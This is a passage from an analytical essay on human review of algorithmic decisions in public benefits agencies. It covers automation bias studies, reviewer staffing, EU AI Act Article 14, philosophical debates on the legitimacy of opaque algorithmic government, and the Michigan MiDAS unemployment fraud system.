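The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. They again showed no special deference to the algorithm, but this time they showed no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the improvement may fade as people forget the scandal.

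These results do not show that reviewers catch bad advice, since people may defer too much to both algorithms and experts. Selective adherence is also hard for an agency to notice, because a clerk who carefully checks flags on majority families but accepts those on minority families without checking could still reject an ordinary share of flags overall.

Reviewers may not notice discrimination by the software either. EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission research team, ran an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They followed a discriminatory system as often as one designed to be fair. The fair system reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that people monitoring an algorithm were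 less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

### Reviewers at work

The best evidence in favour of human judgement comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a US county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, they could look at a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. They did not have to use the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

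Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The workers did not simply follow the score, since they did not increase investigations of the children it rated as high risk. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's past, so they could concentrate on what had changed. The two researchers also estimate that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They could not test this directly, because letting the algorithm decide by itself was neither legal nor practical.

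In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges in an American city who could override an algorithm when deciding whom to release before trial. When the judges overrode it, 90% of them performed worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

Grimon and Mills suggest that their better result may have come about because the social workers had information that the algorithm lacked and discussed each case as a group. A lone clerk who sees the same records as the software has neither advantage. Knowledge that software lacks may also matter at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) found that the share of cases analysts completed on time was 5 percentage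 points lower when an algorithm, rather than a manager, assigned their work.

Fear of blame affects decisions too. Albright, an economist, compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with similar cases in which they did not. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. She attributes this to judges facing less blame for a mistake if the algorithm recommended the same thing. This may help defendants whom judges would otherwise jail out of caution. In a benefits agency, the same incentive could work against claimants, because a clerk who wrongly rejects a fraud flag takes the blame alone.

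Other trials suggest that agencies cannot predict how their staff will use a tool, or rely on the staff's opinion of it. Managers at public employment agencies hoped that predictions of how long people would stay unemployed would shift caseworkers' effort towards those most at risk. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) found that caseworkers did change their behaviour, but not in the intended way. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in Colorado that suggests questions for staff to ask when they investigate unemployment claims. Staff rated it highly, but it did not improve the quality or speed of their work compared with colleagues who did not use it.

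### The staffing arithmetic

Of the five things a reviewer needs, time is the easiest to calculate. The fraud system in the earlier example produced 58,500 flags a year, and a full-time official works about 1,600 hours.

| Minutes per flag | Hours of work a year | Full-time staff | Flags per person in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,950 | 1.2 | 240 |
| 10 | 9,750 | 6.1 | 48 |
| 30 | 29,250 | 18.3 | 16 |

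A clerk who has half an hour to review a flag can compare the rent record with the receipts and perhaps phone the landlord, but one who has two minutes can only read the score and a summary, which other software may have written. The agency can truthfully tell parliament in either case that a person reviewed every flag.

The number of flags the reviewers rejected would be a better figure to ask for. More than five in six of these flags point to honest people, so careful reviewers should reject most of them. If they uphold 95%, at least 46,575 of the flags they uphold are wrong. The right rejection rate depends on how accurate the flags are, so the agency would first need to investigate a random sample of them thoroughly.

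Suppose a two-minute check clears 20% of the 49,500 honest people and a half-hour check clears 80%. These rates are invented. The 17 additional officials would then clear 29,700 more people. At 60,000 euros a year per official, that would cost about 34 euros per additional person cleared, far less than a month's rent. But the agency pays for the officials, while the tenants bear most of the cost of the mistakes, so the two-minute check looks cheaper in the agency's accounts.

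The design of the screen also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If the clerk can approve a flag with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it, the agency discourages her from disagreeing, even if every manager tells her she is free to do so.

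An agency that can't afford 18 reviewers may send them only some of the cases. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of how public services can check their AI systems, argues that oversight therefore depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If the software passes on only the cases where its confidence is low, even competent reviewers won't see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. Adding a random sample of the other cases would give the agency some chance of finding those mistakes.

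### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, addresses several of the reviewer's needs. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits or whether to reduce or reclaim them. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has published the Act with its latest amendments marked.

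Under Article 14, the company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
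- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Under Article 26, the body that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

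This covers information, competence and authority fairly well. Neither article sets a minimum time for review or expressly protects a reviewer who disagrees, although "support" could perhaps be read to include enough time. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether requiring awareness of automation bias is enough, and argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of that bias. A clerk with 240 flags to clear by the evening would have to rely on the score even if the provider warned about over-reliance in its manual and on every screen.

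None of these oversight duties applies yet. For uses such as benefits, they were due to begin in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it does not. An agency that introduces a benefits system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could have more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies to it.

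### Does review excuse bad systems?

Green's more serious charge is that human review helps governments defend systems they should not use at all. When critics say that an algorithm is inaccurate or biased, the agency can reply that an official makes the final decision. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin accepted risk scores in criminal sentencing because judges kept their discretion over how to use them. If officials cannot correct the errors, the faulty system stays in place and the reviewer becomes its moral crumple zone, taking the blame when it fails.

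Santoro wants governments to assign responsibility at the design stage and calls reliance on later review the "oversight fallacy". Under Robodebt, a clerk who checked only the software's arithmetic would have approved almost every debt, because the sums were right even though the method was unlawful.

The reply is that reviewers do catch errors when agencies give them a fair chance. Green himself acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many mistaken scores, a case examined in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). That study also cites earlier research in which people showed less automation bias when they had to account to others for their decisions. Accountability may therefore be what makes someone review properly, rather than a result of the review, as is usually assumed. Help with the task may matter too. In a parole experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve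 Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that people made fairer decisions with AI when they received explanations of how fair its recommendations were.

The reply is convincing for mistakes in individual cases, where a reviewer may know something the software doesn't, but it does not answer the criticism of systems with an unlawful method or a bad objective. The social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial used a predictive score that outside researchers had reviewed favourably. They were free to ignore it, and nobody had asked them to correct for the faults of a bad tool.

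Green would still allow human review, but he wants an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits a particular decision and to produce evidence that the proposed form of review works. The agency could use the algorithm only after the public had been able to examine the justification and evidence and a democratic process had approved them. Grimon and Mills's results are the kind of evidence he asks for, so he and defenders of review disagree largely about who has to prove what, and when.

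An agency may be unable to show that review works until it has tried the system. The Colorado trial suggests a way round this, because Magesh and colleagues used real claims from the past. The benefits agency could test its clerks on old cases, some of them wrongly scored, much as it could test its machine auditor with planted faults.

### Approving cases or answering for the system

A clerk who approves single cases and an official who answers for the whole system can notice different problems. Suppose the agency changes a form, and the fraud scorer starts to misread it. It produces 200 wrong flags in one week, ten for each of 20 clerks. Each clerk may reject all ten without realising that they have a common cause. An official who receives the totals could spot the pattern, but she would not know that one of the flags affects a tenant whose rent is due on Friday.

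The clerk is therefore more useful to the tenant, provided she can restore the payment herself. The official is more useful to the parliamentary committee because she can explain why the agency set the threshold where it did, how many minutes it allows for each flag and what share of flags its reviewers reject. If her answers are poor, the committee can criticise her and press the minister to remove her. The committee would learn about only one file by questioning the clerk, and punishing her would leave the threshold and the two-minute limit unchanged.

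*Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who justifies the assessment of a system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. It also notes that one public body may hold the first two roles, in which case the agency would be scrutinising its own assessment. The trigger should be specific. For example, the agency might adopt a rule that it will stop acting on flags if reviewers miss more than a third of the wrong ones in a test. Without such a rule, an official could keep delaying action to wait for another month's figures.

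A named official depends on what her staff report, and they can easily leave out problems, as the Robodebt managers did when they omitted complaints from their briefings. She could also move to another post before the damage comes to light, or she may not get the staff she needs. If she asks for 18 reviewers and the minister funds one, she should be able to put the request and the refusal on record, so that the committee knows to call the minister. She should also be able to suspend automatic payment cut-offs until the staff arrive.

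## Whether government by opaque systems can be legitimate

The official who answers for the fraud scorer may be unable to explain why the tenant scored high, and if the model is complex enough, nobody else can either. A government that cannot explain its decisions may have no right to enforce them, even if most are correct. Critics often call automated decisions illegitimate, but Stone and Mittelstadt complain in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) that these critics rarely draw on what political philosophers have written about legitimacy. Danaher does draw on that work, adapting an older argument about whether the wisest people should rule.

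### Rule by those who know best

The American philosopher David Estlund calls rule by the people who know most "epistocracy". He opposes it but thinks the case for it is hard to answer. Danaher sets out that case in four steps:

1. Some outcomes are good whatever procedure produced them, and we should judge public decision procedures by whether they reach such outcomes.
2. In any society, some people know better than others which outcomes those are.
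3. If such people exist, a procedure is more likely to be legitimate when they have all or most of the power to decide.
4. So procedures are more likely to be legitimate if authority lies with a knowledgeable elite.

In *Making truth safe for democracy*, Estlund argues that even if some people are wiser than others, their wisdom does not justify giving them power. He asks "Who will know the knowers?" because nobody's wisdom is so plain that every reasonable citizen must accept it. He does not want to defend democracy by denying that political questions have right answers or, like Socrates, by denying that anyone is wise enough to rule.

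In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund proposes that a justification of political power must survive every "qualified" objection. A mistaken objection can still qualify, but a complaint that an arrangement gives too much power to the fairies does not. He leaves open exactly which objections qualify.

Estlund applies the test to a proposal by John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century liberal, to give educated people extra votes. He grants that a well-educated population will tend to rule itself more wisely, but it doesn't follow that the educated part of a population would rule the rest more wisely. The people who get an education may have other features that cancel its benefits, such as being more racist than everybody else. A critic of Mill doesn't have to prove this, since a reasonable suspicion is enough.

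The same objection applies to software. A benefits agency might show that its model makes fewer mistakes than its clerks, but a tenant could still reasonably suspect that the model is biased against her district because it was trained on lopsided inspection records. Under Estlund's test, the agency could not use the model's accuracy to justify its authority until it had shown that her suspicion was unreasonable.

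Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Estlund on Epistocracy* that this reply does not block every form of epistocracy. He also points out that a group might know best about only a few decisions, and only for a while, so the knowers need not be a permanent class of clever people. Danaher borrows this wider definition because it lets him substitute a computer system for the group.

### Danaher's threat of algocracy

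Danaher thinks both outcomes and procedures matter for legitimacy. A court that treated witnesses cruelly would not become legitimate by reaching more accurate verdicts, and a court that treated everyone with respect but regularly reached harmful ones would not be legitimate either. His own argument concerns procedure:

1. Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
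2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. So reliance on such systems threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

He expects governments to reach this point gradually and for good reasons. He gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, so unrelated products sit side by side. The method wastes less space and stock, and anyone can understand its purpose, but no worker can find anything without the software. A government could likewise start with systems that are easy to follow and add to them until nobody can trace a decision.

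Danaher argues that a rough understanding of these systems is not enough, because a state that coerces people as moral equals must let them examine and criticise the factors it relies on. Taxpayers, for example, would need to know more than that an audit system looks for likely tax evaders, though they would not need every technical detail.

He also doesn't expect governments to build systems that people can understand. Companies protect their models as trade secrets, and agencies keep theirs secret to prevent cheating. The workings of models that learn from data often can't be put into words. New software is also built on old software, so even someone who understood each part would need a long time to work out what the whole does. If a few programmers did understand it, they would hold the power, which would again be epistocracy.

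### Why he does not recommend resistance

The writer Evgeny Morozov has urged people to politicise and sabotage such systems. Danaher doubts that this could work across the whole of government, because devices that collect data are everywhere and people have stopped noticing them.

Danaher's main objection to blocking such systems is moral. Tax evasion takes money from public services, tax agencies are short of staff, and software can find patterns in financial records that officials miss, so blocking it would also harm people. It might make procedures less fair too. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky argues that automation can protect minorities by limiting the discretion of biased officials, and he suspects that some of the unease about algorithms comes from a majority that benefits from this bias. Danaher does not go that far, since programmers can build their own biases into software, though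 the Dutch childcare scandal gives Zarsky some support.

Chomanski (2022) reaches a similar position in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*. He accepts that the threat is real and sees troubling implications for social justice, but finds good reasons for governments to use algorithms to support decisions.

These arguments are convincing against a ban on all such systems but weaker against refusing to use them in particular areas. A government can let software pick tax returns for audit and keep it out of decisions that end a family's income, much as the Emirati minister promised.

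### Four ways to keep people involved

Danaher considers four ways people might still take part if governments use these systems, and thinks none is enough by itself.

Human review is the most familiar safeguard, but it fails if the model cannot be interpreted, because the reviewer can examine only the result. A legislature could permit only interpretable models, though this would somewhat reduce accuracy and go against the wishes of the agencies and companies that profit from the others. Most citizens and judges would still need experts to tell them what an interpretable model does, and would rarely feel able to contradict those experts. *Beyond transparency* makes the related argument that publishing how systems work, or giving explanations of the form "you would have qualified if your income had been 200 euros lower", leaves people in a problematic relationship of dependence.

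Danaher admits that people already depend on experts, but he regards this as a compromise that we should overcome if we can. That is a demanding standard, because few tenants could explain the housing regulations that clerks used to apply by hand. If legitimacy requires this much understanding, much of government fell short before computers arrived.

Another proposal is to enhance citizens' minds. In a 2013 paper, Danaher suggested that drugs or brain implants could help people process more information and control distorting emotions. He now thinks that this would narrow the gap between ordinary people and experts, but not between experts and machines. Moderate enhancement would raise more people to the level of the ablest humans, who cannot follow the most complex systems either. The technology would also have to exist, reach everyone and come with a large programme of public education.

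"Sousveillance", or watching from below, means citizens recording the authorities. It works against a dishonest official. The tenant could record her interview at the benefits office and prove that she handed over her receipts, but the recording would not show how the model used them.

The last idea is to give each citizen an AI system of her own. Danaher was writing before capable chatbots existed, and today the tenant can ask one to explain a decision letter, but his objections still apply. The agency has data on a million claims, and she has data only on her own. Her assistant comes from a company she cannot check. She may also just do whatever it advises. Danaher's example is chess, where at the time the best teams paired a computer with a person who was not a top player, because top players second-guessed the machine too often. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human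 partner has little to add.

Some philosophers hold that tools such as notebooks and phones can be parts of a person's mind, in which case the assistant's understanding might count as its user's. Danaher replies that legitimate participation needs conscious understanding, and that a person who uses a calculator does not consciously follow its steps. He also considers merging human brains with the machines. This is speculative, and it might leave no separate individuals for liberal principles to protect.

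He thinks the most promising solution combines two of these. The law would allow only systems that the ablest people can understand, and enhancement would bring everyone else up to their level. He doubts that enhancement would arrive in time. The legal restriction, however, needs no new technology. A legislature could already restrict decisions about essential benefits to hand-written rules and models that experts can inspect.

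### Volkov on what makes opacity wrong

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, thinks Danaher's argument oversimplifies. In his view, opacity takes away legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations the government owes the public. He adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to such obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards we use to criticise human rulers apply to them with less force. He concludes that critics of rule by algorithm need a different argument, not that such rule is legitimate.

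The claim about opacity is plausible. Suppose a city uses a model that nobody understands to time its traffic lights, and everyone's journeys get shorter. Drivers cannot understand how the lights are timed, but it is hard to name anyone the city has wronged. If the same model decided whose rent to pay, the city would owe each tenant a reason and a fair hearing, and opacity could prevent it from providing them. Danaher's first premise does not distinguish the rent decisions from the traffic lights.

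The claim about obligations matters less for governments as they are now. A ministry that uses a model still has all its duties, as the Albanian Constitutional Court held, even if the model has none. If the benefits agency cannot give the tenant a reason because it bought a model that produces none, the agency has failed her. Volkov's problem becomes serious only in the kind of government he has in mind, where no human institution is responsible for the decisions.

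### Better results as a justification

Instrumentalists think good results make power legitimate. An essay on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a political philosophy blog, argues that if any form of epistocracy, even with its flaws, performs better than democracy, we ought to adopt it. Someone who accepts this could also argue for government by software if it performs better than democracy.

Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, replies that the instrumentalist view would also justify a wise and kind dictator, whom people would still have good reason to overthrow. He takes seriously the example that makes the view attractive, in which a patient prefers a more effective treatment to one that doctors can explain. But he points to conditions in medicine that are often missing in government. Trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients have grounds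 to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. A benefits agency under orders to save money does not always share the tenant's goals.

"Better results" also need a measure. Suppose clerks make 3,000 mistakes in 100,000 renewals, and a new model makes 1,000:

| | Clerks | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Paid someone who was not entitled | 2,800 | 100 |
| Refused someone who was entitled | 200 | 900 |
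| All mistakes | 3,000 | 1,000 |

The model has cut mistakes by two-thirds, but more than four times as many households have wrongly lost their rent money. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to evict a family than to overpay one, which can't be determined from the model's accuracy. Citizens need to see both rows to argue about it. An instrumentalist therefore has to let the public check at least the results. Robodebt, whose managers counted reviews and savings, shows what can happen when an agency chooses its own measure of success.

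### Officials are opaque too

Nobody can directly observe an official's reasoning either, and people often invent the reasons they give for a decision after making it. If legitimacy requires understanding how the decision-maker reached a conclusion, human government may also be illegitimate.

Lazar thinks this is too gloomy about human reasoning and misunderstands what an explanation is for. A public body can show, without analysing anybody's private motives, which rules it followed, what evidence it used, whether it treated similar cases alike and whether the person who decided had the power to do so. Much of this is also possible for software.

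Software is sometimes easier to examine than an official. The Dutch risk model left a better record than the official who deleted his searches. An investigator can also rerun a model with only the applicant's nationality changed, which is impossible with an official.

Another advantage of human officials is that they belong to a profession whose members share standards, question one another and can refuse to cooperate. *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* argues that the opacity of machine learning keeps its results from becoming a meaningful part of such a community, though it accepts that privatisation arguably has a similar effect. Livermore's essay in The Regulatory Review points out that the American founders relied on friction between human institutions as a defence against tyranny. Secrecy weakens these checks, but colleagues can still challenge a secretive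 official unless the agency has replaced the whole office with one model.

### Raz and what a citizen must be able to check

These arguments all ask what a government owes its citizens. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, started from the citizen's side. The problem that Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, sets himself is what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, which he called the service conception, is that authority is justified when it helps people to do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions:

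- The person acts better on the reasons that apply to her if she follows the authority's directives than if she follows her own judgement.
- On this matter, acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself.
- The authority bases its directives on reasons that already apply to her.

A doctor on an aeroplane who tells a passenger how to help someone having a heart attack can meet all three. The passenger already has a duty to help, and following the doctor is the best way to fulfil it.

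Raz's theory concerns the duty to obey, so it does not apply directly to a stopped payment, which does not require the tenant to do anything. Suppose the agency also tells her to repay 1,800 euros. She has a reason to return money she was not entitled to. The agency probably knows better than she does how the regulations apply to a given rent, but she knows better whether she paid that rent. So the agency may have authority over the calculation but not over the facts of her tenancy. If the model raised her debt because of her district, the third condition fails, because her district has no bearing on what she owes.

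None of this requires her to understand the model. But Raz added in 2006 that "to exist authorities must be knowable". Kirby reads this to mean that the person must believe that the authority meets the conditions, and that an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter must be able to confirm it. However, Kirby shows that other parts of Raz's work allow a government to have authority over people who wrongly deny that it does. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* criticises the whole theory because of the knowability condition.

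Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, gives a reason for requiring that people be able to identify an expert. Following an expert is supposed to make up for a person's own mistakes, and it cannot do so if she makes just as many mistakes in choosing whom to follow. Suppose she judges correctly 70% of the time, a real expert 90% and an impostor 40%. If she picks the expert six times in ten, she will be right 70% of the time (54% through the expert and 16% through the impostor), which is no better than judging for herself. If she picks the expert eight times in ten, she will be right 80% of the time.

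Somebody must be able to test an opaque system's record. This is possible where its decisions can later be checked against the facts, as when receipts show whether a tenant paid her rent. The record must also be honest. If an agency counts every refusal that nobody appeals as correct, the system will look more accurate the more people it discourages from appealing.

Viehoff thinks we can tell whether a shoemaker is good without being able to make shoes, but can judge someone's moral record only by our own moral views. People who disagree about how to weigh a family's need against the risk of fraud will therefore recognise different experts, and no single expert will have authority over them all. They could agree to obey whatever carries the government's seal, as children obey parents without asking why, but he thinks this policy would very probably not be worth adopting. His argument suggests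 that a model's record could support its authority on what a tenant is owed under the rules, but not on what the rules should be.

He also notes that an office can have authority for reasons other than expertise, such as the need to coordinate what people do. The benefits agency may get its authority from a statute and use the model only as a tool. The model would then need no authority of its own, but the statute would have to allow the agency to use it.

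Critics of Raz object that his theory cannot deny legitimacy to a rational and expert dictator. *The Limits of Razian Authority* considers this objection stronger than the complaint that he sets no limits on what an authority may decide. A very reliable machine would raise the same difficulty, because his three conditions for legitimacy do not mention who gave the authority its power.

### Lazar's duty to explain

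Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same in return. In his view, except when the stakes are overwhelming, power is permissible only if it serves good ends, those who hold it use it in the right way (procedural legitimacy), and they have a right to it because the people they govern have authorised them (proper authority).

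Both depend on what he calls publicity, meaning that a reasonably competent citizen can find out whether the requirements are met. He imagines a town that uses a computer to choose 1,000 litter constables at random and keeps no record of the choice. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some rubbish. The town may have appointed her, but she cannot show it, so it is doubtful that she has given you any reason to obey. People also cannot withdraw authority they do not know they have given, or enforce limits if they cannot see when someone crosses them.

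The duty to explain follows, because citizens cannot make these checks unless those in power can explain how they decide. According to Lazar, they owe this mainly to the political community and only partly to the person whom a decision affects. They need not explain every decision in advance, but they must be able to do so when asked, and it can be enough to explain how the whole system works. For the benefits agency, such an explanation would have to cover:

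- the rules that the software applies, and whether anyone changed them to suit the software
- the data behind the model, and whether the agency may use such data for this purpose
- whether a different result would follow if only an irrelevant feature, such as ethnicity, were different
- whether a tiny change in the data, or an equally good model, would reverse many decisions
- which people made the important choices, and who authorised them

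Applying Lazar's list would have exposed Robodebt at the first item, since the averaging rule had no basis in law. The list also shows that a model can be opaque in one way and open in others. For example, anyone can ask whether nationality was among the 400 variables in a neural network, even if nobody can trace how the network combined them.

Designers also make value judgements that are hard to see in the results. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) reports a test of four leading language models on three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five. When this meant only pulling a lever, all four models intervened more often than people did. When it meant pushing someone off a bridge or letting a patient die who would otherwise have lived, Claude was very reluctant and the other three were willing. An agency that changed suppliers could therefore change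 how its software weighs one person's interests against another's without any public decision.

The usual objection is that explanations help people to cheat. Lazar replies that a government owes its explanation to the community, so it can sometimes give it in confidence to the community's representatives. This also partly answers Danaher's worry about experts. An elected committee would still rely on experts, but it could hire its own and compare their advice. Lazar treats legitimacy as a matter of degree, so a government that explains some of these things is more legitimate than one that explains none.

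### One correct decision, several verdicts

The views are easiest to tell apart when the machine is right. Suppose the tenant has moved in with her partner without telling the agency. A model infers this from hundreds of records, using a pattern no expert can describe, and the agency ends her benefit and asks for 1,800 euros back. The model makes fewer mistakes of every kind than the clerks did.

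An instrumentalist would not object, because the decision is correct. Danaher would still see a loss of legitimacy, because neither the claimant nor anyone else can examine the factors behind it. Volkov's approach would require a critic to name the right or obligation that the agency had violated, which would not be difficult if the law entitles the claimant to reasons. On Raz's view, she already knows where she lives, so the demand can bind her at most on the amount, and only if she could find out that the agency calculates such amounts reliably. Lazar would ask whether citizens can establish that parliament allowed the agency to infer people's living arrangements from such records, and that the agency treats similar claimants alike.

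If an independent auditor published the model's error rates, the instrumentalist would have proof of how accurate it is, and Raz's condition would be easier to meet. Danaher's objection would remain, because the public would still know nothing about the factors the model uses. Lazar's would be only partly answered, because error rates do not show who authorised the search through her records.

Lazar's account is the most useful of these for judging a real agency. It requires things that the agency can produce and an outsider can check, and it doesn't require citizens to understand software better than they have ever understood officials. Its weakness is that an agency can explain a system well enough to parliament while an individual claimant still has no idea what to dispute. Whether the law gives her a right to her own explanation is a separate question.

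### Whether people accept automated decisions

Researchers can measure belief in legitimacy. Abiri thinks this belief can fail even when a system works well, as it did with social media. Platforms made it much easier to speak and organise, yet people came to question why a few companies should set the rules. He argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a similar crisis of legitimacy.

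Experiments suggest that people accept machines that decide single cases more readily than machines that govern. In a 2020 study by Theo Araujo and colleagues, *In AI We Trust?*, 958 people in the Netherlands judged decisions in the media, health and justice. They often rated decisions by AI as highly as those by human experts, or higher, although many worried about automated decisions in general. Also in 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people about decision-making in the European Union. Participants tended to see AI as illegitimate when it decided alone. When politicians and AI decided together, participants rated the process and its results no worse than those of politicians alone, but they still thought the existing system gave citizens more say.

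In a more recent experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), Alexander Wuttke, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr had people read about uses of AI in taxation, welfare and law enforcement. People who read about the gains in efficiency trusted the institution more but felt that citizens had less control. When the descriptions drew attention to decisions that are hard to understand, challenge or reverse, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. A government that advertises only the speed of its new system may therefore gain support that it loses when people learn how the system works.

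It is also unclear whether people value having a say for its own sake. Engel describes a laboratory experiment in which participants earned money from a tedious task and owed 30% of it in tax, which went to organisations on a list of ten. They could pay for more influence over which organisations received the tax. The more influence a scheme offered, the more they paid for it and the more honestly they paid their tax. But most correctly believed that the others would choose organisations they also liked. Engel concludes that they wanted influence mainly to get the result they preferred. The experiment involved no automated decisions, but it suggests that people may care less about procedure while a system gives them what they want.

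Explanations also affect whether people accept decisions. In experiments on a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud, published in 2023, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen found that explaining a decision increased trust more than making the algorithm available for inspection, though the effects differed between the two cases. This supports giving people reasons, but trust can rise whether or not the reasons are the real ones. An agency that wanted only acceptance could test several refusal letters and send the one that led to the fewest appeals, and some tenants would then accept refusals they could have overturned.

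## Whether citizens can contest a machine's decision

A soothing refusal letter is only one of the things that can keep a tenant from overturning a wrong decision. A successful challenge takes six steps, and failure at one of them usually defeats the rest. Suppose the benefits agency stopped the tenant's payment because its rent record confused her flat with another one, and she has receipts to prove it:

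1. She must learn of the decision, and that software helped to make it, while she can still appeal. If the notice goes to an old address, the deadline passes without her.
2. She needs the reasons. If the letter mentions only "a discrepancy", she may send payslips when the problem is her rent.
3. She needs the evidence. Unless she sees the rent record, she cannot point out that it describes somebody else's flat.
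4. Someone independent must decide the appeal. An office that rereads the same record and the same risk score will probably reach the same result.
5. That person must have the power to reverse the decision. A tribunal that can only return the case to the agency leaves her depending on the agency again.
6. The remedy must reach her in time and cover what she lost. Back payment a year later doesn't undo an eviction.

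A strong step cannot make up for a weak one. If nine in ten wronged tenants get through each step, only 53% get through all six (0.9⁶). If only one in ten sees the notice, even a perfect tribunal can help at most one in ten. A tenant can sometimes skip a step by luck, for instance if she sends every document she owns and the right receipt is among them.

### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that in 2010 the agency owed the federal government 3.8 billion dollars, and that the state's auditor thought it might have overlooked millions in overpayments. The agency hired several companies to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). From October 2013 to August 2015, it let the software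 decide many fraud cases alone.

MiDAS compared people's claims with their employers' records. Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a summary of a federal appeal ruling, describes a rule under which MiDAS automatically found fraud if someone had earned wages during a quarter but reported no income for some week of it. This rule was bound to catch honest people, such as a cook who worked in January, lost his job and truthfully reported no income in March. The mistake resembles Robodebt's averaging.

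The agency sent suspects a multiple-choice questionnaire and gave them ten days to answer, but did not tell them why it suspected them. According to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, one question was whether they had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits. Choosing an incriminating answer led to an automatic finding of fraud, and so did failing to reply, as Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) explains. Many people never replied because the agency sent the questionnaires to online accounts they no longer used. Most learned of the finding only after the deadline to appeal had passed.

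The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) shows how a challenge could fail. Teddy Broe, one of the people who sued, had stopped using his online account when his benefits ended, so he missed the agency's messages. By the time he wrote to appeal in April 2015, the agency was demanding more than 8,000 dollars. It took his tax refunds in May and at first rejected his appeal as late.

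Grant Bauserman did see his notice, and he protested in time against a demand for 19,910 dollars. The agency still took his tax refund six months later, before reviewing the information he had sent. In autumn 2015 it decided in favour of both men and returned their money.

In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a case in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the head of the agency's collection unit testified that she had no power to stop collection. Callers who asked her staff about an appeal had to hang up and dial another number, because the agency did not transfer calls between its lines.

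The agency later re-examined every fraud finding from the period that nobody had appealed. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud, or 70%, were wrong. The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 findings. In most of the reversed cases, the agency had overpaid people, but they had not meant to cheat. Investigators had a lower error rate, which suggests that human involvement helped, but they may have received different kinds of cases, and they were still wrong almost half the time.

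Appeals had resolved only 4,955 other cases, about 7% of all fraud findings. An official who judged MiDAS by the number of successful appeals would have thought it fairly reliable.

### How long relief took in Michigan

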